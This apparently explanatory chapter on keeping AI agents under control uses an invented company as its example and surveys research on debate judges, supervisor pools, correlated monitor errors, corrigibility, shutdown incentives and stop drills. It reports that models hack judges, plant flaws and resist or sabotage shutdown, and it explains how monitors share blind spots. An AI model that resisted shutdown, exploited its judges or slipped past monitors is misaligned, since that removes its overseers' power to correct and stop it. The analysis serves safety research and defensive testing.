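The evidence on debate with human judges is encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve. Groups that used weighted voting did best, improving from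 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

These gains are real, but a judgement that is right 58 per cent of the time is only 8 points better than a coin toss, which is too unreliable a basis for letting an agent pay invoices.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

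*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of when AI judges benefit from a critic. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

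The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues admit that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company can test both conditions before it relies on a critic. They also found that one critique was as useful as a longer exchange. For the billing program, the company could therefore have one independent model look for faults and make the judge run a test for each reported fault.

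Debate can also protect a judge during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that awarded the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

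| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. They think that without such limits, training by debate would probably end with the judge being hacked.

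Adversarial debate may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead had the two models work through their disagreement together, step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average but hurt the two stronger groups of judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

### Overman and Bayati's pools of supervisors

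Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way for a pool of weaker supervisors to restrain an agent that takes a long series of actions, whereas a debate ends in a verdict on one answer. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*, the supervisors can be people or AI systems, and people can use the method with a model they did not build and do not fully trust.

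At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Every supervisor then scores every option. The system adds up how far the scores for an action differ from the scores for the fallback, and chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

Here U is the agent's own rating, Δ is the total difference in the supervisors' scores, and λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system adjusts its caution:

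new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise. The company chooses α, the share of harmful actions it will tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments.

Suppose an agent rates sending 200 refunds at 0.9 and asking a person at 0.2. Ten supervisors each score the refunds 0.1 differently from the fallback, so Δ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the refunds have a net value of 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, and the agent sends them. If they prove fraudulent, λ rises to 0.785 (with α = 0.05 and η = 0.3). The next identical proposal has a net value of only 0.115, which is less than 0.2, so the agent has to ask a person. It takes 19 harmless actions to bring λ back to 0.5, which keeps harmful actions to about one in 20.

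Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of harmful actions will not exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof needs some demanding assumptions:

- **The fallback is always harmless.** This fails for work such as dispatching ambulances.
- **Someone finds out whether each action did harm.** The proof tolerates limited delays and random errors. But if nobody discovers a theft, the system counts it as a harmless action and becomes less cautious.
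- **The supervisors score every other action differently from the fallback.** If none of them sees any difference, Δ is 0 and no amount of caution blocks the action.
- **The average is what matters.** At a million actions a day, even a target of 1 per cent would allow 10,000 harmful ones. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

They tested it on 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it was told to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten supervisors running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patches and a few random files from the project.

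| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the simplest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Pool with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Pool with a target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The pool met its target of 5 per cent flawed patches exactly, but the supervisors' judgement contributed little. Compared with always using the simplest patch, the company would solve seven more problems and install 15 flawed patches. If it ignored the supervisors and used the thorough patch in one case out of 11, chosen at random, it could expect 5 per cent flawed patches and 13.5 per cent of problems solved, which is nearly as good. The method's real strength is that it adapts. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, the pool stayed within about two points of its target, whereas a fixed random rule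 would not have.

Human supervisors would make the method slow. If ten people each spent a minute on each of three options, every action would take half an hour of combined work. A company could accept that for a change to its billing program, but not for routine edits.

### When supervisors share blind spots

All ten supervisors in that experiment ran on Claude Haiku, which comes from the same developer as the agent's model. They saw different files, which gave them some variety, but all of them would miss any kind of flaw that Claude Haiku can't recognise, which is the same common-cause failure that affects servers.

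*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so people may come to rely on AI supervisors just as those supervisors become less independent of the models they supervise.

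A simple calculation shows how much agreement between judges is worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If every pair of judges had this correlation, the average of their verdicts would be about as reliable as that of three and a half independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

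Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The true value also depends on which judges err on the same cases, so a few with the same blind spot can change the result of a vote.

Choosing a supervisor from another developer is a sensible first step, but it isn't enough on its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends running the supervisor on a different model from the agent's, partly because models prefer their own outputs and two copies of one model might collude. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge from different vendors and found that they still made many of the same mistakes.

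A supervisor's confidence may not reveal its mistakes either. One AI overseer in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Another overseer's confidence fell by almost 16 points when it made this mistake, enough to serve as a warning. The company therefore has to test each supervisor before relying on its reported confidence.

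The company can also use planted cases to test for shared blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of 200 planted cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same cases. If they miss 12 of the same cases, the second monitor adds much less protection than its detection rate suggests, and the company would do better to spend the money on evidence from bank records or network logs.

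### The AI Nanny

Some writers have proposed ending the regress with a single supervisor more capable than anything it supervises. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a "mildly superhuman" system that would watch over the whole world in order to delay the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by AI, until people had worked out how to make it go well.

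Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do ever more damage with it, and that human institutions are too slow to prevent this. His proposed AI Nanny would therefore have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its work, and would also help end disease and scarcity.

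He plans several limits on this power. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

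All of these limits are part of the Nanny's own programming. No person could stop it, and Goertzel does not describe any outside mechanism that could. He says the Nanny might be as far above people as people are above apes, a gap that would make it hard for people to supervise it. He considers the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. He replies "Oops," and defends the plan on the grounds that the alternatives may be worse.

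Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the most important objection in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligent system that reliably keeps humane goals. If they are right, the Nanny would not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve them before switching it on.

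Goertzel considers the Nanny much easier to build because it would not radically redesign itself, so its makers would not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesigns. This removes one hard problem, but the makers would still have to specify the goals correctly and ensure that the system had adopted them. For example, the Nanny could obey the rule about majority opposition only if it could predict what billions of people would think of an action and described that action to itself fairly. Goertzel concedes that there is no perfect way to specify the goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon have the better argument here, since a supervisor with worldwide powers could do irreversible harm through one misunderstanding.

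Alexey Turchin also thinks that Goertzel's Nanny would be hard to control. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, he looks for the simplest system that could do the job and proposes one closer to a human being, such as a working model of a human mind or a group of people equipped with narrow AI (systems that each do one kind of task). This would make the technical problem smaller, because people would understand such a supervisor better than an alien superintelligence. But a very large political problem would remain. The supervisor would still police the world through the computers it ran on, and people with that much power can abuse it even if their software works correctly.

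### A narrow tool that people direct

The invented company's oversight tool needs much less intelligence and power than a Nanny. It covers only the company's own agents, and its gateway only has to look up permissions. People decide what counts as harm, and they can replace the tool if it works badly.

*FAI-complete*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, extends Muehlhauser and Salamon's kind of objection to tools. It argues that a tool AI would have to decide how many resources to use and how to present its answers accurately and understandably, and could go catastrophically wrong in so many ways that it would need the full solution too. This is a fair warning about a very capable general assistant, but a gateway that checks a list makes no such decisions.

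The tool's AI monitors are harder to classify because they do have to interpret what agents are doing, but they need not be thought of as minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. He contrasts this with the usual picture in studies of superintelligence, a rational agent pursuing a goal. A monitor built as a service would receive one agent's log, return a score, and keep neither memory nor powers of its own. The model inside it could still have unwanted tendencies, but this design would limit what they could lead to.

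A narrow tool can still miss a harmful act too subtle for its monitors and overseers to detect, but it can at least stop the agent from deploying work that nobody can check. The company could have the agent deliver the 20,000-line billing program in parts small enough for people to review and test, and refuse to install it as a whole. Until people have checked those parts, the company could keep billing with the old program, which is slower but familiar to the staff.

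## Designing AI systems that accept being stopped

The stops described so far don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A developer can also try to train agents not to resist being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The invented company rents its model, so it can't do this training itself, but it has to decide how far to rely on a provider that claims to have done it.

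### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a data migration and nothing if an overseer stops it first, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. If the agent leaves the stop button alone, it scores 5 points on average. If it can reduce the chance of being stopped to 10 per cent by doing something that lowers its score for finishing to 9, it averages 8.1 points. The same calculation applies to any other task with these scores and probabilities.

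Soares and colleagues point out that an agent maximising one goal would resist programmers who tried to give it another, even if it knew they had meant to give it the second goal all along, because the change would score badly by its current goal. Their paper *Corrigibility* covers agents that maximise an expected score, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises that paper's results on shutdown resistance to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

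The argument applies only to an agent that can take being stopped into account and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind that meets neither condition, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising an expected score. The argument is therefore a warning about agents that pursue goals consistently, and it can't be used to predict how often a particular language model will resist being stopped.

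### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted a goal that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
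4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Full corrigibility asks for more, including that the agent repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

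### Compensating the agent for a stop

Another approach is to give the agent points when someone stops it. The table shows the migration agent again with a third option, in which the agent gives up 1 point to raise its chance of being stopped to 90 per cent.

| Points for a stop | Leave the button alone | Pay to avoid a stop | Pay to invite a stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Avoid |
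| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Invite |

Too small a reward violates the second requirement, and too large a reward violates the third. An agent that wants to be stopped but can't reach the button is particularly dangerous, because it might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

A reward of 10 works only while finishing the job is also worth 10. If the migration turns out to be worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20 points and avoiding the stop is worth 27.1. The compensation therefore has to follow the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, began from the idea of an AI system that does not care whether someone destroys it, and Soares and colleagues turned a version of his technique into a formula. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus

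f = E(N | no press) − E(S | press)

Here N is the score from the normal goal, S is the score for shutting down, and E is the average the agent expects, given its first action. The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down.

This method, utility indifference, meets the first requirement. It also removes the incentive in the table, since the agent will not give up anything to change the chance of a button press. It meets the fifth requirement only in a qualified sense, because before the press the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button.

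That behaviour makes it fail the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt on command would take a little extra work, which is useful only if someone presses the button. The agent won't do that work, however little effort it takes and however dangerous the machines are.

The second and third requirements also fail, though less obviously. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so this plan scores 10 under the formula. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely. For the same reason,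 it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. In the invented company, an agent like this might get itself stopped whenever a job went badly.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The building-site problem seems harder to them because the compensation itself causes it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving agents the goal of shutting down, which the third requirement forbids. An agent that gained access to its own off-button would press it and do nothing worse, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown. The paper argues that the danger of such agents manipulating people into stopping them is not so serious. That is hard to accept for an agent that handles customers' money, since a fraudulent payment would be a quick way to get an overseer's attention.

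### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Agents that learn by trial and error can acquire a bias against interruption without reasoning about being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners value the outdoor work more. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

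Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. Orseau explains in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* that the supervisor takes control for a while and the agent treats the shutdown as its own choice. An agent is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

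Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of the future reward from each action, but they update it differently:

- **Q-learning** adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the *best* next action.
- **Sarsa** adds it to the discounted value of the next action that the agent *actually takes*.

Suppose going outside gives a robot no immediate reward but leads to a place where the best action is worth 10. Half the time, a supervisor forces the robot to halt there, which is worth 0. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at 9 because it ignores the forced halt, while Sarsa values it at 4.5. If staying inside is worth 6, only the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small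 change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by having it update with the action the robot would have chosen itself.

The proofs assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in each one. Constant interruption would prevent that exploration, so some presses of the button must have no effect at first, and the chance that a press works then rises towards certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. With the schedule they use for this result, about one press in 14 would still do nothing after a million steps. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop, so the company would need a separate one that works every time.

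"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, and names policy search as a doubtful case. Developers mostly use policy search methods to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the proofs do not cover the invented company's agents. Scheduled interruptions are also unsolved. Staff who stop an agent at two every night want it to put its work in order first, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

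*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies this kind of approach as ignorance and reports that it is, in a certain sense, equivalent to indifference. Neither approach gives the agent a reason to value the button.

### The off-switch game

An agent might value its off button if it treated a press as information about what its overseer wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants whatever its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide.

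If an action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A perfect overseer approves the action only when it is good, so deferring to the overseer yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer errs at rate *e*, she blocks some good actions, which lowers the payoff from deferring by 6*e*, and approves some bad ones, which lowers it by another 8*e*. Deferring then yields 6 − 14*e*. The table compares this agent with one that is 99 per cent sure the action is good.

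| | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to one who errs at rate *e* | 6 − 14*e* | 9.9 − 10.1*e* |
| Deferring is best if *e* is below | 43% | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. An agent that is certain whether the action is good has nothing to learn from the overseer, so it has a reason to bypass her if she might make a mistake.

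An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is good, and the overseer errs one time in ten. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it bypasses the overseer and acts. In reality, acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6, because the overseer would have prevented most of the harm.

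*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human overseer has limited rationality, an AI agent leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the overseer wants. Developers should therefore not build agents on models that ignore this uncertainty.

An agent that doubts everything defers about everything and does little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. In some cases the agent should not defer at all. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. An agent's confidence should match how often its actions turn out well. If the actions it is 99 per cent sure about turn out well only 90 per cent of the time, correcting its confidence would make it defer to overseers who err up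 to 18 per cent of the time, rather than only to those who err up to 2 per cent of the time.

### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the agent is uncertain about whatever its programmers got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a certain loss as a gain. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent of the total, the error leads the agent to ignore a shutdown instruction and cause a loss of 50 points. This adds up to an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, while the most anyone can win in the game is 2. The agent is uncertain about the overseer's preferences, as the theory recommends, but it never doubts the faulty formula it uses to interpret them.

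Requiring the agent to obey a shutdown command, whatever it calculates, fixes the game and gives it an expected value of 0.9. The losses return if the agent can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that unless a system is free of such errors, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is the strongest objection, because people most need the button when the programmers have made a mistake they don't know about.

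Neth questions two other assumptions. In one example, an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The margin is so small that if the assistant mishears her answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better not to ask. Neth also argues that an agent may reasonably avoid information if, for example, it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will interpret new evidence correctly.

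The agent may also know things that the overseer does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
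|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system, where a crash is possible, and agree on the new one. They then average 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version. Under the best plan, then, the assistant runs code without asking her in half the cases, even though it shares her goals and she makes no errors of reasoning.

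If the user could see everything the assistant sees, the assistant could always defer without making the outcome worse. An approval screen that shows evidence from independent systems gives the user more of that information. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less.

### An agent that learns when to ask

The game also leaves out the overseer's time. Suppose each question takes 1 point off the agent's score. The agent that is 60 per cent sure should still ask, because deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 5 points. The agent that is 99 per cent sure should act, because acting is worth 9.7 points and asking is now worth only 8.9. An agent that takes a million actions a day would be useless to the invented company if it asked about every one.

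Besides using pools of supervisors to restrain an agent that nobody fully trusts, Overman and Bayati have studied agents that people design from scratch. Homeland Security Newswire describes a cooperative game in which the agent learns when to check in with a person and when to act alone. The goal is that the agent's drive towards independence never harms the person's interests.

This approach suits a company that wants to extend an agent's freedom gradually. A new agent might ask about every refund, then stop asking about small ones after overseers have approved several hundred. But the agent learns from the overseers' bad habits too. If they approve refunds without reading them, a long run of approvals looks like evidence that the agent no longer needs to ask. The company should therefore set a fixed limit on what the agent may do alone, however well it seems to be doing.

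### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why even this is difficult, and they cover a wider class of agents than the results in *Corrigibility*. In rough terms, they hold that:

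- An agent that prefers one state of the button will try to bring that state about.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference.
- The more patient an agent is, the more it will pay now to control the button later.

The third theorem is troubling because long projects require patience. Suppose an agent would gain 10 points in ten days, but only if it prevents a shutdown that is otherwise certain. If the agent halves the value of a reward for each day of waiting, it will give up at most 0.01 points today to prevent the shutdown, but if it takes off only 1 per cent a day, it will give up as many as 9.

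An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley suggests going through them one by one. Developers would need a condition that they can train a useful agent to violate and whose violation helps keep the agent under control. At first glance, he finds none that clearly meets both requirements.

#### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up the condition that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two €10 notes will choose whichever one you add a cent to. Someone with a preferential gap between a career in music and one in law may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds €100 to its offer.

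Thornley's agent would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in each, but it would have no preference between outcomes of different lengths. It would reject an option if another did better at every length. For example, it would not give up 1 point to make a shutdown less likely if that left it worse off at every length.

| | Stopped after one day | Runs for two days |
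|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 |
| Pay to avoid a stop | 9 | 19 |

An ordinary agent would accept a loss to cut the chance of being stopped from 50 to 10 per cent, because its average outcome would still rise from 15 to 18. Thornley's agent would not, because the loss leaves it worse off whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time. It also needs no compensation formula that would have to be readjusted when its prospects improve.

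The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they let an agent make trades that leave it worse off. An agent might swap one outcome for another that it can't rank against the first, then swap that for a slightly worse version of the first. A capable agent might avoid such losses by completing its preferences, including forming one about shutdown. It could also avoid them while leaving its preferences incomplete, by refusing any option worse than one it had already given up. This answers the objection in principle, but whether training produces an agent that follows this rule, and keeps following it in new situations, is still an empirical question.

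Another difficulty arises when an agent finds a better use for the parts of its own shutdown button, a case Carey used against indifference. If this earned Thornley's agent 1 extra point, it would have 11 or 21 points instead of 10 or 20, so his rule would favour dismantling the button. The rule would also stop the agent from spending a point to repair a broken button. Thornley says his problem leaves out repair, so someone else has to keep the button working.

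### Resistance in current models

Some language models resist shutdown in tests. Thornley cites findings that models sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown and give the reason the theory predicts, that it would keep them from achieving their goals. Such statements are weak evidence about behaviour, because what a model writes about resisting shutdown may not match what it does.

Schlatter and colleagues measured what models did and found that the rate of sabotage depended heavily on the model and the design of the scenario. Each percentage describes one model in one set-up, so a low figure is no better a guide than a high one to how the hypothetical company's agents would behave.

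It is also unclear why the models resisted. They may have reasoned, as in the coffee argument, that they couldn't finish the task if they were shut down. Or training may have rewarded them so consistently for finishing tasks that the habit outweighed the instruction to allow shutdown. The right remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model that has confused its priorities, but some models resisted even when the instruction was explicit. In either case, the overseer needs the same protection against an agent that keeps working after she tells it to stop.

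### What the training adds to an external stop

Suppose the company's gateway fails to block an agent once in 100 stops, and the agent ignores an order to stop once in 20. Relying on the agent's training alone would mean five times as many failed stops as relying on the gateway alone. If the failures were independent, both together would fail only once in 2,000 stops. The failures probably are not independent, because an agent that resists may look for flaws in the gateway. But most stops involve agents that are not trying to resist, and a cooperative agent helps when the gateway has an ordinary fault.

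Training may help most with what the infrastructure cannot control. An agent that met the full definition of corrigibility would report a broken shutdown button, tell its overseer which payments are still pending, and build only subagents that also accept shutdown. Staff would still have to check the agent's report against the bank's records, but they could start with the payments it listed.

Training can't replace the external stop because the same error can ruin both the agent's work and its willingness to halt, as in Carey's example. Confirming that the training succeeded is also hard, because pressure on a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Perez's review of the engineering work on resistance finds real progress but no robust solution. A gateway that refuses inference doesn't depend on a theory of what the agent wants, and engineers can check it like other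 conventional software. If a provider reports that its new model accepted every shutdown in testing, a company choosing between models can reasonably prefer it, but should leave the gateway's short permissions unchanged.

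## Testing the tool and deciding whether to rely on it

The company's engineers can read the gateway's code, but they learn whether a stop works only by stopping something. Before they test anything, they should write down in numbers what the tool must prevent, because a team that sees the results first will be tempted to set the pass mark just below them. The invented company might set four requirements:

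- A stop order ends an agent's activity within 30 seconds on every route the tool is meant to cut.
- A stopped agent stays stopped through a restart, an update or a restored backup.
- If an agent starts collecting customer records, the tool halts it before it can send them anywhere. The company's limit on reading records gives the overseers an hour.
- Overseers order a stop in at least 80 per cent of planted cases.

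### Seven tests

| Test | What counts as a pass | Way of losing control it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tool's log with records from the bank, the cloud provider and the network | Every action in the outside records also appears in the log | Bypass |
| Time the whole response, from an agent's first suspicious step to the halt | The halt comes before the harm would, at any hour of the week | Delay |
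| Stop a working agent without warning | All activity ends within 30 seconds, and the dashboard matches the outside records | Subversion and delay |
| Restart the tool while an agent is stopped | The agent stays stopped, and after an old backup no agent runs at all | Reset |
| Replay past incidents | An alert arrives in time whenever the agent misbehaves | Delay |
| Plant known bad cases in the review queue | Overseers stop at least 80 per cent of them | Disuse |
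| Have outsiders repeat the tests and look for new routes | They get the same results and find no way round the tool | Bypass and subversion that the company's own testers overlooked |

The coverage test has to start from the outside records. If the bank lists 412 payments by agents and the tool's log contains 411, one payment took a route the company had missed. This comparison finds only routes that agents have already used, so somebody also has to look for unused ones. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A smaller company can hire security testers to do the same.

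For a replay, staff can either run the monitor on a recording, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, or rebuild the situation and let an agent act again. A live agent may behave differently each time, which OpenAI attributes in its own replays to randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Staff should therefore run each live replay several times.

### Stop drills

A stop drill gives the clearest result with an agent built for the test. Every second, the agent writes the time to a test record, requests a page over the network and sends one cent to another company account. An overseer orders a stop at 10:03:00, and staff look up the agent's last entry in each system. If the test record ends at 10:03:12 but the payments continue until 10:09:40, the payment route stayed open for more than six minutes after the order, whatever the dashboard showed.

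Some drills should test the staff as well as the machinery. In OpenAI's September sandbox escape, most of the delay came after staff had seen the alert, so a drill timed from the stop order would not have measured it. The company should therefore sometimes plant an alert at three in the morning and time the whole response.

Other drills should cover difficult conditions, such as a partial network failure, a stop halfway through a customer's data migration, or an order to stop all 1,000 agents at once. Operators may have little notice before a large stop. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 after the government demanded it.

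To test for a reset, staff stop the drill agent and restart the tool while the agent's program keeps requesting inference. An idle agent would pass this test even if the restart had erased the stop. Staff then repeat the test with the midnight backup, and the tool should refuse to start and leave every agent halted. They should normally use a spare copy of the tool with a few test agents, since halting the real fleet for ten minutes costs about €3,300. Once or twice a year they should test the live tool, because its settings may differ from the spare's.

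### What a run of clean drills supports

If each stop fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, 300 drills would all succeed only 4.9 per cent of the time. After 300 drills without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

The general rule comes from finding the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance:

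(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean drills | Failure rate is below about | Time needed at one drill an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 125 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 years 5 months |

If the company's overseers order ten real stops a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean a failed stop every ten days on average, so 300 clean drills are not enough. With 3,000 clean drills, the company can expect an average of at least 100 days between failures. If one drill fails, the company needs about 475 drills in total to support the same 1 in 100 failure rate that 300 clean drills support.

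The formula works only if the drills are independent. If staff run all 300 in one afternoon on one server, every drill may miss a fault that appears only under heavy load or after a software update. Spreading the drills over different servers, hours and kinds of work makes the result more believable.

#### Agents that recognise a test

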